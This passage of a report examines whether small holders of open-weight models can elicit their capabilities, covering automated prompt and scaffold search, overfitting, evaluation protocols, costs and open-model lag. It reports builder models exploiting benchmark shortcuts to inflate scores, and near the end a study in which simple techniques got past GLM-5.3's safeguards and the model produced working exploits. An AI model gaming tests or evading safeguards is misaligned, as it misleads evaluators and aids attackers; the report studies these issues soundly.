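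Automatic elicitation works as a loop. One model, the builder, proposes a prompt or scaffold for a target model, which can be the builder itself. The target attempts practice tasks, and a program scores the results. The builder then reads the failures and writes a new version, and the search keeps any version that raises the score. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a search method that several later studies use or test, the builder is a coding agent that can open the code, scores and logs of every earlier version. *Self-Harness* (2026) has a model make small edits to its own scaffold and accepts only those that improve performance without lowering it too much elsewhere.

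The loop requires practice tasks with reliable scores, a capable builder, and enough computing to run the target many times. Short questions take little computing, but long agent runs take a lot. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) describes searches that test many candidates as too expensive for users who keep adapting agents to new tasks.

### How GEPA improves a prompt

GEPA is a free program that rewrites prompts and leaves the model's weights alone. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe its steps:

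1. Pick a prompt from a pool, which at first contains only a simple one.
2. Run the target with this prompt on a few practice tasks. Record its reasoning, its score and any written feedback, such as an error message.
3. Have a model read these records, work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the same tasks again. If the score rises, test the new prompt on a larger set of tasks and add it to the pool.
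5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the larger set.

In the first step, GEPA draws at random from the prompts that are best on at least one task, favouring those that lead on more tasks. It does this because always picking the prompt with the best average tends to get the search stuck on one idea. On four test sets, drawing at random in this way raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model from 2025, by about 12 points, compared with 6 for always picking the prompt with the best average.

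One prompt was for writing the second search query in a system that searches twice before it answers a question. The original was a single line. GEPA replaced it with instructions to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first search had found the population of a parish and the question was about the whole region, the second should look for the region.

Across six test sets, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2% to 54.9%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 48.9%, despite using 24,000 attempts per test set compared with about 1,800 to 7,100 for GEPA. GEPA's gains ranged from 2 points on following instructions to 20 points on questions that require several searches. Reinforcement learning did better than GEPA on competition mathematics.

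Qwen3 8B also did the rewriting in these runs, so a small holder could have done all of this without a closed model. The same prompts, unchanged, raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model, by 9 points, while prompts written specifically for that model raised it by 12.

### Strong models building for a weaker one

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models build whole scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks were 3,900 questions about what people believe and want, from four test sets. BigToM's questions are about a character who may or may not have seen something change. Hi-ToM's are about beliefs about other people's beliefs, up to four levels deep. In MMToM-QA, the model infers someone's goals or beliefs from their actions, and in MuMA-ToM it does this for several people who interact.

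Each builder received instructions, an example of how to call the target, and 195 practice questions with answers. It had no internet access but could write any program. The target, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged 48.8% without a scaffold and 76.3% across 57 runs with one. Every run beat the score without a scaffold, and the best, with GPT-5.5 as the builder, reached 91.2%. A scaffold that people had designed for such questions reached 93.9%.

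| Builder | BigToM | Hi-ToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 56.9% | 41.2% | 46.9% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 80.3% | 84.2% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Opus 4.7, highest effort | 97.0% | 79.1% | 78.8% | 87.6% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 71.2% | 77.8% | 77.7% | 81.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 97.7% | 71.2% | 74.2% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0% | 73.2% | 61.8% | 59.3% | 71.3% |
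| Opus 4.7, lowest effort | 88.7% | 68.8% | 60.9% | 65.9% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.1% | 64.9% | 61.9% | 47.4% | 68.1% |
| Codex-5.3 | 98.3% | 62.5% | 56.3% | 52.8% | 67.5% |
| Grok-0.1 | 61.3% | 59.2% | 53.7% | 51.1% | 56.3% |

Part of the improvement came from fixing a poor default. MMToM-QA offers two options per question, so random guessing would score about 50%, yet GPT-5.4-mini got 41.2% with the plain prompt. It probably gave many answers in a format the grader could not read. All 57 scaffolds enforced an answer format.

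BigToM also contains a shortcut, because the question often reveals whether the character saw the change, and a simple program can work out the answer from that. In the runs that recorded how each answer was produced, code alone gave about 94% of the BigToM answers, compared with 36% for MuMA-ToM. BigToM accounts for about 40% of the average gain, but the average on the other three sets still rose from 48% to just over 70%.

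One of Opus 4.7's scaffolds answered every question with code and scored 87.9%. GPT-5.4-mini, the target model, answered none of the questions, so the score measures Opus's programming rather than any latent capability in the target. Qian and colleagues don't regard such shortcuts as cheating, because finding structure in a task is part of a builder's skill. A holder who only wants correct answers may agree, as long as future questions have the same structure.

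The experiment also shows how much the builder matters. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) treats writing a useful scaffold and benefiting from one as separate abilities, and GPT-5.4-mini was much better at benefiting. When it used a scaffold it had built itself, it gained 19 points, more than half of them from BigToM and almost none from MuMA-ToM. A stronger target has less to gain. With five of the builders, Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 76.1% to 87.1%, but nearly all of the gain came from BigToM, and its scores fell slightly on the two sets where it had started above 80%.

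Builders typically tested their scaffolds five times, for a total of about 1,000 practice questions. Qian and colleagues don't report what these tests or the builder's own work cost. For a holder with unusual tasks, the practice answers may be the larger expense. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to write and check each one, 195 answers take more than 32 hours.

### Dependence on a closed builder

The best builders in that experiment were all closed models, so a small holder who copied the method would rely on a company that can raise its prices or withdraw the model. This is less serious than relying on a closed model for every task, because the holder keeps the finished scaffold as a set of files. But the holder needs a builder again whenever its tasks or target model change. The builder also reads the practice tasks and the failures, which a hospital may not be allowed to send to an outside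 company if they contain case notes.

Open-weight builders exist, though the best closed one is ahead. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, compared Kimi K3 with four Claude and GPT models. Each builder improved a simple agent for a fixed target model, and its result was the share of the possible improvement it achieved on unseen tasks:

share = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

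With all builders working in OpenCode, Kimi K3 achieved 41% of the possible improvement over the original agent on questions about office documents, 16% on research in a fixed collection of texts, and 12% on command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 achieved 63%, 48% and 29%. Kimi K3 was roughly level with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The original agent scored 34% on the office documents, so Kimi K3's average score there was about 61%.

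Ursekar and colleagues made the starting agents deliberately basic, about as good as the weakest free scaffolds or worse, so their results don't show that Kimi K3 could improve on a good free scaffold. They also didn't limit the computing that the builders used for themselves.

In *HarnessTTT*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) used much smaller open models as both builder and target. Both started as Qwen3.5-9B. The target's weights stayed fixed, while the builder was trained on the results of its own scaffolds. The tasks were 14 problems for which a program can score any proposed solution, such as packing circles into a space and speeding up code for graphics processors.

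On circle packing, the target model's score rose to 2.636, matching the best reported result. The same target model scored 1.17 with OpenEvolve, a free search program. The scaffolds also raised the average scores of five other, larger models by 1 to 13 points on eleven problems, although Ma and colleagues ran only one search per model.

The builder needed a lot of practice on each problem. In the standard setup, it wrote 32 scaffolds in each of 20 rounds, and the target could have up to 20 solutions scored with each scaffold, for a total of 640 scaffolds and up to 12,800 scored solutions. A holder with a machine that can train the builder can do this for circle packing, but not for legal advice that a person has to grade.

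### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

A search that keeps the best of many versions also keeps lucky ones. Suppose a builder writes ten equally good scaffolds, each of which gives the target an even chance on every task, and tests them on 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 7 percentage points

and the best of ten such scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high. The winner would appear 11 points better than it is. In most of Ursekar and colleagues' runs, the final score was indeed below the best score the builder had seen during its search.

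Builders also exploit quirks in the practice tasks. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divided the gains from automatic search into three parts:

gain = overfitting + extra computing + remainder

Claude Opus 4.8 built the new scaffolds, and most of the target models were open Qwen models. The researchers measured overfitting by removing the shortcuts they could find and recording how far the score fell. They measured the effect of extra computing by letting the original scaffold use as much computing as the new one. In the 21 cases with a clear gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%, so at most about a third came from better scaffolds.

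In one set of mathematics questions, 21 of the 35 practice questions included an option saying that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proved. That option was the right answer every time, and all three search methods found this pattern. New questions from the same source had the same pattern, so testing on them did not fully expose the problem. With one of the resulting scaffolds, a tiny Qwen model correctly answered all 53 new questions that included the option, but only 22 of the 71 that did not.

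The results on software repair were better, and most of the gains were still present in the remainder. Even there, two of the four Qwen models that Ding and colleagues tested with *Meta-Harness* did worse on new tasks than with the original scaffold.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared automatic search for better scaffolds with using the same amount of computing for more attempts. They tested three closed models, which built scaffolds for themselves, on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. When no tests were available to score the attempts, the models averaged 68.2% with the original scaffold, 67.4% after automatic search, and 72.3% when they made five attempts and chose one themselves. GPT-5.4's score fell by almost 6 points after the search. When tests were available, scores reached 69.7% with automatic search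 and 82.0% with five attempts, keeping any that passed.

That comparison favours repeated attempts in one respect, because a holder can reuse a scaffold on new tasks that have no tests. But when Wang and colleagues also built scaffolds on 45 tasks and tried them on 34 others, the average stayed at 63.2%. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) reports a similar search for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, in which the best of ten new scaffolds solved 70.8% of the tasks, the same as the original.

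Automatic search worked much better on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. When Claude Opus 4.8 could rewrite its own memory, instructions and tools as it played, its score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with the same number of moves. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The games give detailed feedback, and the models adapted their scaffolds to each game, so the gains did not have to carry over to other tasks. Hand-built scaffolds also help more in such games than in ordinary programming.

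### When rich holders automate too

Well-resourced holders can run the same loop with better builders and larger budgets. Raising the builder, Opus 4.7, from its lowest to its highest effort increased GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 71.1% to 85.6%. On circle packing, Ma and colleagues reached 2.515 after 15 rounds with 32 scaffolds per round, while no search with 16 or fewer scaffolds per round exceeded 2.074. A company can also use a builder it has not released.

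Automating elicitation therefore removes much of the advantage of employing engineers, but not the advantage of having more computing power or more scored practice tasks. A large company may have records of millions of past customer requests and how each one ended. A hospital would have to produce its practice answers by hand, although hospitals with similar work could share the job. If a hundred hospitals split 195 answers that take ten minutes each, each hospital would spend about 20 minutes, and all of them could use the resulting scaffold.

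## Whether a small holder can find out what its model can do

Hospitals that share a scaffold still don't know how well the model handles new cases. To find out, a hospital has to test the model on work that nobody used for tuning, then decide which failures are due to the model itself. If only rich holders can afford to do this properly, they keep an advantage even where prompts and scaffolds are free, because a small holder may never notice that its model could do much better.

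### The steps of a proper test

METR's 2024 guidelines for evaluators describe such a test in detail. METR wrote them with dangerous abilities in mind, mainly the ability to act autonomously, but the procedure would also suit tests on contracts or case notes. The score should reflect what the model could do after a plausible amount of further work, without the tester having to do all of it.

1. Do basic elicitation. The model should follow instructions, reason step by step, use its tools and have some way of handling jobs longer than its context window.
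2. Run it on a set of practice tasks, find out why it fails, and improve the setup.
3. Run it on a held-out set of tasks that played no part in the tuning.
4. Look for warning signs. A much higher score on the practice tasks suggests overfitting, and many failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation.
5. Put a well-known model through the same procedure and see whether its score is about what people would expect.
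6. Write a report that explains why each imperfect run in the final test went wrong.

Someone who downloads a post-trained model can skip much of the first step. The practice stage also has a stopping rule, which helps anyone with a small budget. Once testers have fixed the simple faults and dealt with the five most important causes of failure, they can stop if new kinds of failure keep appearing.

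Under METR's recommendations, the testers state in their report that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to prove them wrong. A small holder can't pay for another team, though with a popular open model it can wait to see what other users get it to do. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet followed them in a full evaluation.

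Under the AI Security Institute's 2025 protocol, researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, check that test answers have not leaked into the tuning, and report the methods that failed as well as those that worked. A small holder can copy all of these ordinary experimental practices. But the institute also describes elicitation as partly a craft, with methods that often transfer poorly between models and tasks. It has a working group for the more intuitive side, while a law firm with one engineer does not.

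### Sorting the failures

METR's guidelines sort failures into spurious ones, real ones and trade-offs. Suppose the law firm tests an open model on reviewing contracts and sees these:

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| The model replies that it can't open attachments, although it has a tool for this | Spurious | Fixes it wherever it appears, even in the final test |
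| The model misunderstands how two liability clauses interact | Real | Tries to improve this on the practice contracts, then accepts any failures that remain |
| The model checks every clause so carefully that it runs out of tokens on long contracts | Trade-off | Either fixes it in the final test, or works on it in practice and accepts what remains |

An attentive person with no legal training could spot and correct the refusal to open attachments, and the model probably makes this mistake repeatedly. Both features are typical of spurious failures. The misreading of the clauses has no obvious remedy. Telling the model to hurry would help with long contracts but might make it careless with short ones.

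The sorting can change the result a great deal. Suppose the model gets 22 of 40 held-out contracts right, and of the 18 failures, 5 are spurious, 4 are trade-offs and 9 are real. The score is 55% as it stands, 67.5% if the spurious failures count as successes, and 77.5% if the trade-offs count too.

METR allows testers to count a spurious failure as a success without running the task again. This makes sense when the aim is to find out how dangerous a model might be, because overestimating the model is the safer mistake. A firm that will send the results to clients is safer underestimating it, so the firm should fix the fault, run the contract again and count only what the model then gets right.

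The reference model is also less useful to the firm than to METR. Nobody has published scores on the firm's private contracts, so the firm can only check that a stronger model does better than a weaker one. To check its setup, it would also have to run a public test and compare its score with the developer's.

### Staff and money

METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models, and the average long security run in AISI's work cost about $10. With those figures as a guide, and labour at $100 an hour, the law firm's test might cost this much:

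| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking 160 contract tasks | 30 minutes each | $8,000 |
| Tuning prompts and scaffold | Two weeks | $8,000 |
| Reading failed runs | 60 runs, 20 minutes each | $2,000 |
| Running the models | 840 runs at $10 | $8,400 |
| Total | | $26,400 |

The 840 runs consist of five rounds on the 120 practice tasks, plus three runs each of the firm's model and the reference model on the 40 held-out tasks. Contract reviews probably use fewer tokens than hacking does, so the last item may be too high. The estimate for tuning may be too low, since Petrov, Volkov and two colleagues needed five weeks on one set of hacking puzzles. Five weeks of one person's time would bring the total to $38,400.

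People's time makes up about two thirds of the $26,400, so cheaper computing would not help much. When a better model comes out, the firm can keep its tasks and its reference scores, but repeating the tuning, running and reading would cost about $17,200.

For this money, the firm gets a fairly rough estimate. With 40 held-out contracts, a score of 55% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. That is enough to distinguish a model that handles half the contracts from one that handles nearly all of them, but not to choose between two good prompts. Halving the margin would take four times as many contracts.

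The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its guide partly for testers with few resources, and it says it is an open question whether a cheaper version of a test still counts as good practice. The guide covers existing tests that a program can grade. It doesn't cover how to write new tests, and it mostly leaves agents and expert judgement to other documents, although these are the topics the law firm most needs help with.

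As the holder of an open model, the firm has full access to the weights, which many professional testers of closed models lack. It also has as much time as it likes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some outside assessments last more than 20 working days. But the firm usually knows little about the training data or the developer's own tests. That information would help it tell whether the model failed a task because it lacks the capability or because the prompt format was unfamiliar.

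### Borrowing the institutes' results

A small holder can save most of this expense if someone else has already tested the same weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest tasks were suited to technically minded novices, and the eight hardest required at least ten years' experience.

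At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests during 2025, open models had been 6 to 10 months behind.

The lag was larger on the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, where each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the security skill for the next step or just loses track of a long task.

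At the developers' advertised prices, one of these long runs cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten DeepSeek runs would cost about $12. Building the simulated network is the expensive part, and a small holder benefits from AISI's work only because AISI publishes the results.

AISI did not look for prompts or settings that might have improved the open models' results. It says its setup probably underestimates them slightly, but gives no measurement to support "slightly". Closed models might also improve with extra work, so better elicitation on both sides could widen the lag, narrow it or leave it unchanged. The lack of tuning is partly useful to a small holder, because the scores are closer to what a competent team would get without months of work, but GLM-5.2 may be able to do more than they show.

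The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covered more subjects in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), including software, mathematics and science as well as security. CAISI ran the weights on rented servers with the developer's recommended settings, and first reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check the installation. It rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 overall and with Opus 4.6 in security.

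When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a short prompt from the developer to request an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without the prompt, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. CAISI published the prompt, so any holder of the model can now copy it. A holder who had tested the model without it would have had little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

The security results don't show how GLM-5.2 compares with Opus 4.6 on other work. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. A software company that read only the security results and assumed the two models were equal would overestimate GLM-5.2's ability to do this kind of work.

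### What the lag figures assume

Other estimates of the lag cover more models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses Epoch AI's index of security tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists further results, including one on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. *How far behind are open models* combines 17 tests and measures how long open models took to pass each score after a closed model first did.

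| Source | What it measures | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Security (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| *How far behind are open models* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
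| *How far behind are open models* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

Some of the spread comes from the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3, because 29 more days had passed. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

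The larger lag on private questions may mean that developers of open models trained on public tests or on very similar tasks. A hospital's case notes, like private test questions, are not public, so the longer lag is probably the better guide for a hospital. The post speculates that the lag may be even longer on real work, because big closed laboratories have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

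None of these figures describes a model that a holder has adapted to its own work. The test setups also vary. For six of the 17 tests, one independent tester ran every model in the same way. Four other tests rely largely on scores from developers or other teams, who used different prompts or scaffolds. Testers who keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies, and faults in the hosting software could exaggerate the lag. A small holder who rents the model from such a company may get the same weakened version.

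The token budget can matter more than the lag. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research put open models 5.7 months behind on security tasks. In the same study, a budget of 10 million tokens instead of 2 million raised GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon, the length of task it can manage, from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Time horizons in this field have doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was worth

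5.7 × log₂(10.5 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 10 months of progress

An open model with a large token budget might therefore match a newer closed model with a small one, if it uses its tokens equally well. Someone who looks only at the published lag would not expect this.

### Looking it up in academic papers

A hospital might instead turn to the medical literature, which contains thousands of tests of AI models on clinical work. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026, revised September 2026) examines how current such studies are. It covers 18,574 papers that test a named language model in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning, selected from 112,303 records dated between January 2022 and April 2026. A language model extracted the details of each paper, mostly from titles and abstracts.

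The median paper's best model scored 10.45 points below the strongest model available when the researchers ran their tests, as measured on Epoch AI's general index. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The shortfall was growing by about 4 points a year.

By comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open models were an average of 8 points behind the closed ones in early 2026. The typical paper therefore tests a model further from the frontier than the best open models are, so a hospital that relies on the literature could underestimate an up-to-date open model. However, the two figures cover different periods, and the 10.45 points depend partly on estimated test dates. Among the 746 papers that state the test date and test a model with a known score, the median was 3.52 points.

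The papers also report little about elicitation. Of the full-text papers that tested reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. Only 18.4% of all full-text papers gave the test date. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not learn that the researchers tested a small model without tools or reasoning.

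Small handicaps of this kind can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example with nine separate choices, such as tools, prompt and scaffold. If each choice preserves 90% of what the best setup could do, and the effects are independent, the result is

0.9^9 ≈ 39%

Real effects aren't independent, since a longer run can make up for a weak scaffold, as it did on Terminal-Bench. The audit also doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong, because nobody reran the old studies on newer models. A hospital may not find any studies of its own model, either. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a separate review of medical studies in which about two thirds of the models tested were ChatGPT or other OpenAI models.

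### Thorough tests of the wrong abilities

The most thorough elicitation work on open models concerns dangerous abilities. In a framework from November 2026, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, because nobody can take the weights back after release. They also recommend that developers simulate such attempts before release, give auditors full access, and test again after any major change. Staff of Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, helped write the framework.

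The abilities it covers include cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass manipulation. Outside testers choose similar subjects. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only security. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on security and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. These choices make sense for bodies with limited staff and a duty to prevent disasters. But AISI warns against inferring other abilities from its security results, so a hospital that learns from public documents how well GLM-5.2 attacks a network may still not know how well it summarises a patient's history.

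Tests of dangerous abilities are also designed to estimate what the strongest plausible misuser could achieve, whereas a hospital wants to know what its own two engineers could achieve. A scheme from Tse and colleagues would help here. It divides the people who might use an open model into ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors whose money, data and computing power are comparable to a model developer's.

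If a tester ran a model on useful tasks, using a setup typical of each of the four groups, and published the scores, a holder could look up the score for its own level. The difference between the lowest and highest scores would be the elicitation gap between small and well-resourced holders of the same weights. The method exists, because the AI Security Institute already considers in its protocol how much skill, expertise and computing power different misusers have. Applying the method here would still require a set of ordinary tasks and someone to pay for the work.

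### Remedies

Petrov and Volkov propose prizes for getting the best performance out of AI models. They want organisers of hacking contests, of which there are hundreds each year, to add a section for AI agents where many teams would compete. They think such contests could eventually run with little or no outside funding.

Hospitals would find it harder to run a prize contest. A hacking puzzle is solved when an entry finds the secret string it contains, so grading is free. If 20 teams each submitted 40 patient summaries and a doctor needed ten minutes to grade each summary, grading would take 133 hours and cost more than the $7,500 that Petrov and Volkov offered in prizes. A contest helps other holders only if the winners have to publish their methods.

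Public evaluators could spread the cost of grading. If an institute spent $26,400 on the contract test and 1,000 law firms used the results, the cost would be about $26 per firm. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 shows that a government body can test useful abilities alongside dangerous ones. The institutes would need a wider mandate or more staff, and they would still have to choose which professions to serve. A firm with unusual contracts would need to add some of them to the test itself.

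The easiest remedy is for developers to publish their test conditions with the weights. They have already found prompts and settings that work, and Z.ai's mathematics prompt shows how much a few lines can matter. Developers could fill in Gringras and Salahshoor's 13-item checklist for researchers, which covers details such as the date of the test, the reasoning mode, the tools and the scaffold. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that testers who refine their setup record each change, the reason for it and its effect. Such a record of failed attempts could save a small holder weeks. However, developers choose which scores to advertise and may leave out tasks on which their model does badly.

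Two free programs, Inspect and Moonshot, come with many public tests installed, so a small holder can check its installation without writing much code. For programming tasks, the free scaffolds are good enough that most holders of a strong open model lose little by using them. A hospital would still be short of test cases with agreed answers.

### The risk of helping misusers

All of these remedies spread knowledge of how to get more out of open models, and people who want to misuse those models can use it too. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which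 sells competing closed models, but they also say that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Better elicitation might well lower that cost, and it would also shorten the time defenders have to prepare. If open models are four months behind, and a shared scaffold is worth two months of progress on open models alone, defenders have two months to prepare instead of four.

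Sharing only harmless training recipes is not easy. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai said GLM-5.3's security abilities emerged during post-training. If so, a recipe meant to improve a model at ordinary programming could also make it better at hacking.

On the other hand, keeping the know-how scarce does little to stop well-resourced attackers, who can do their own elicitation. Tse and colleagues point out that people with few resources can download a model whose safeguards somebody more skilled has already removed. Secrecy would mainly hold back people in between, who could use a better scaffold but couldn't build one, including nearly every hospital, school and small company with an honest use for the model.

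The objection is strongest against public prizes for hacking, where the winning method is a tool for attack. Organisers could show the method to software maintainers some months before publishing it, or publish only the scores. The objection is much weaker against a set of graded contracts or a prompt for summarising case notes, which would be almost useless to an attacker. General scaffolds and fine-tuning recipes are harder to judge, but many are already free to download, so one more adds little risk unless it is much better than the rest.
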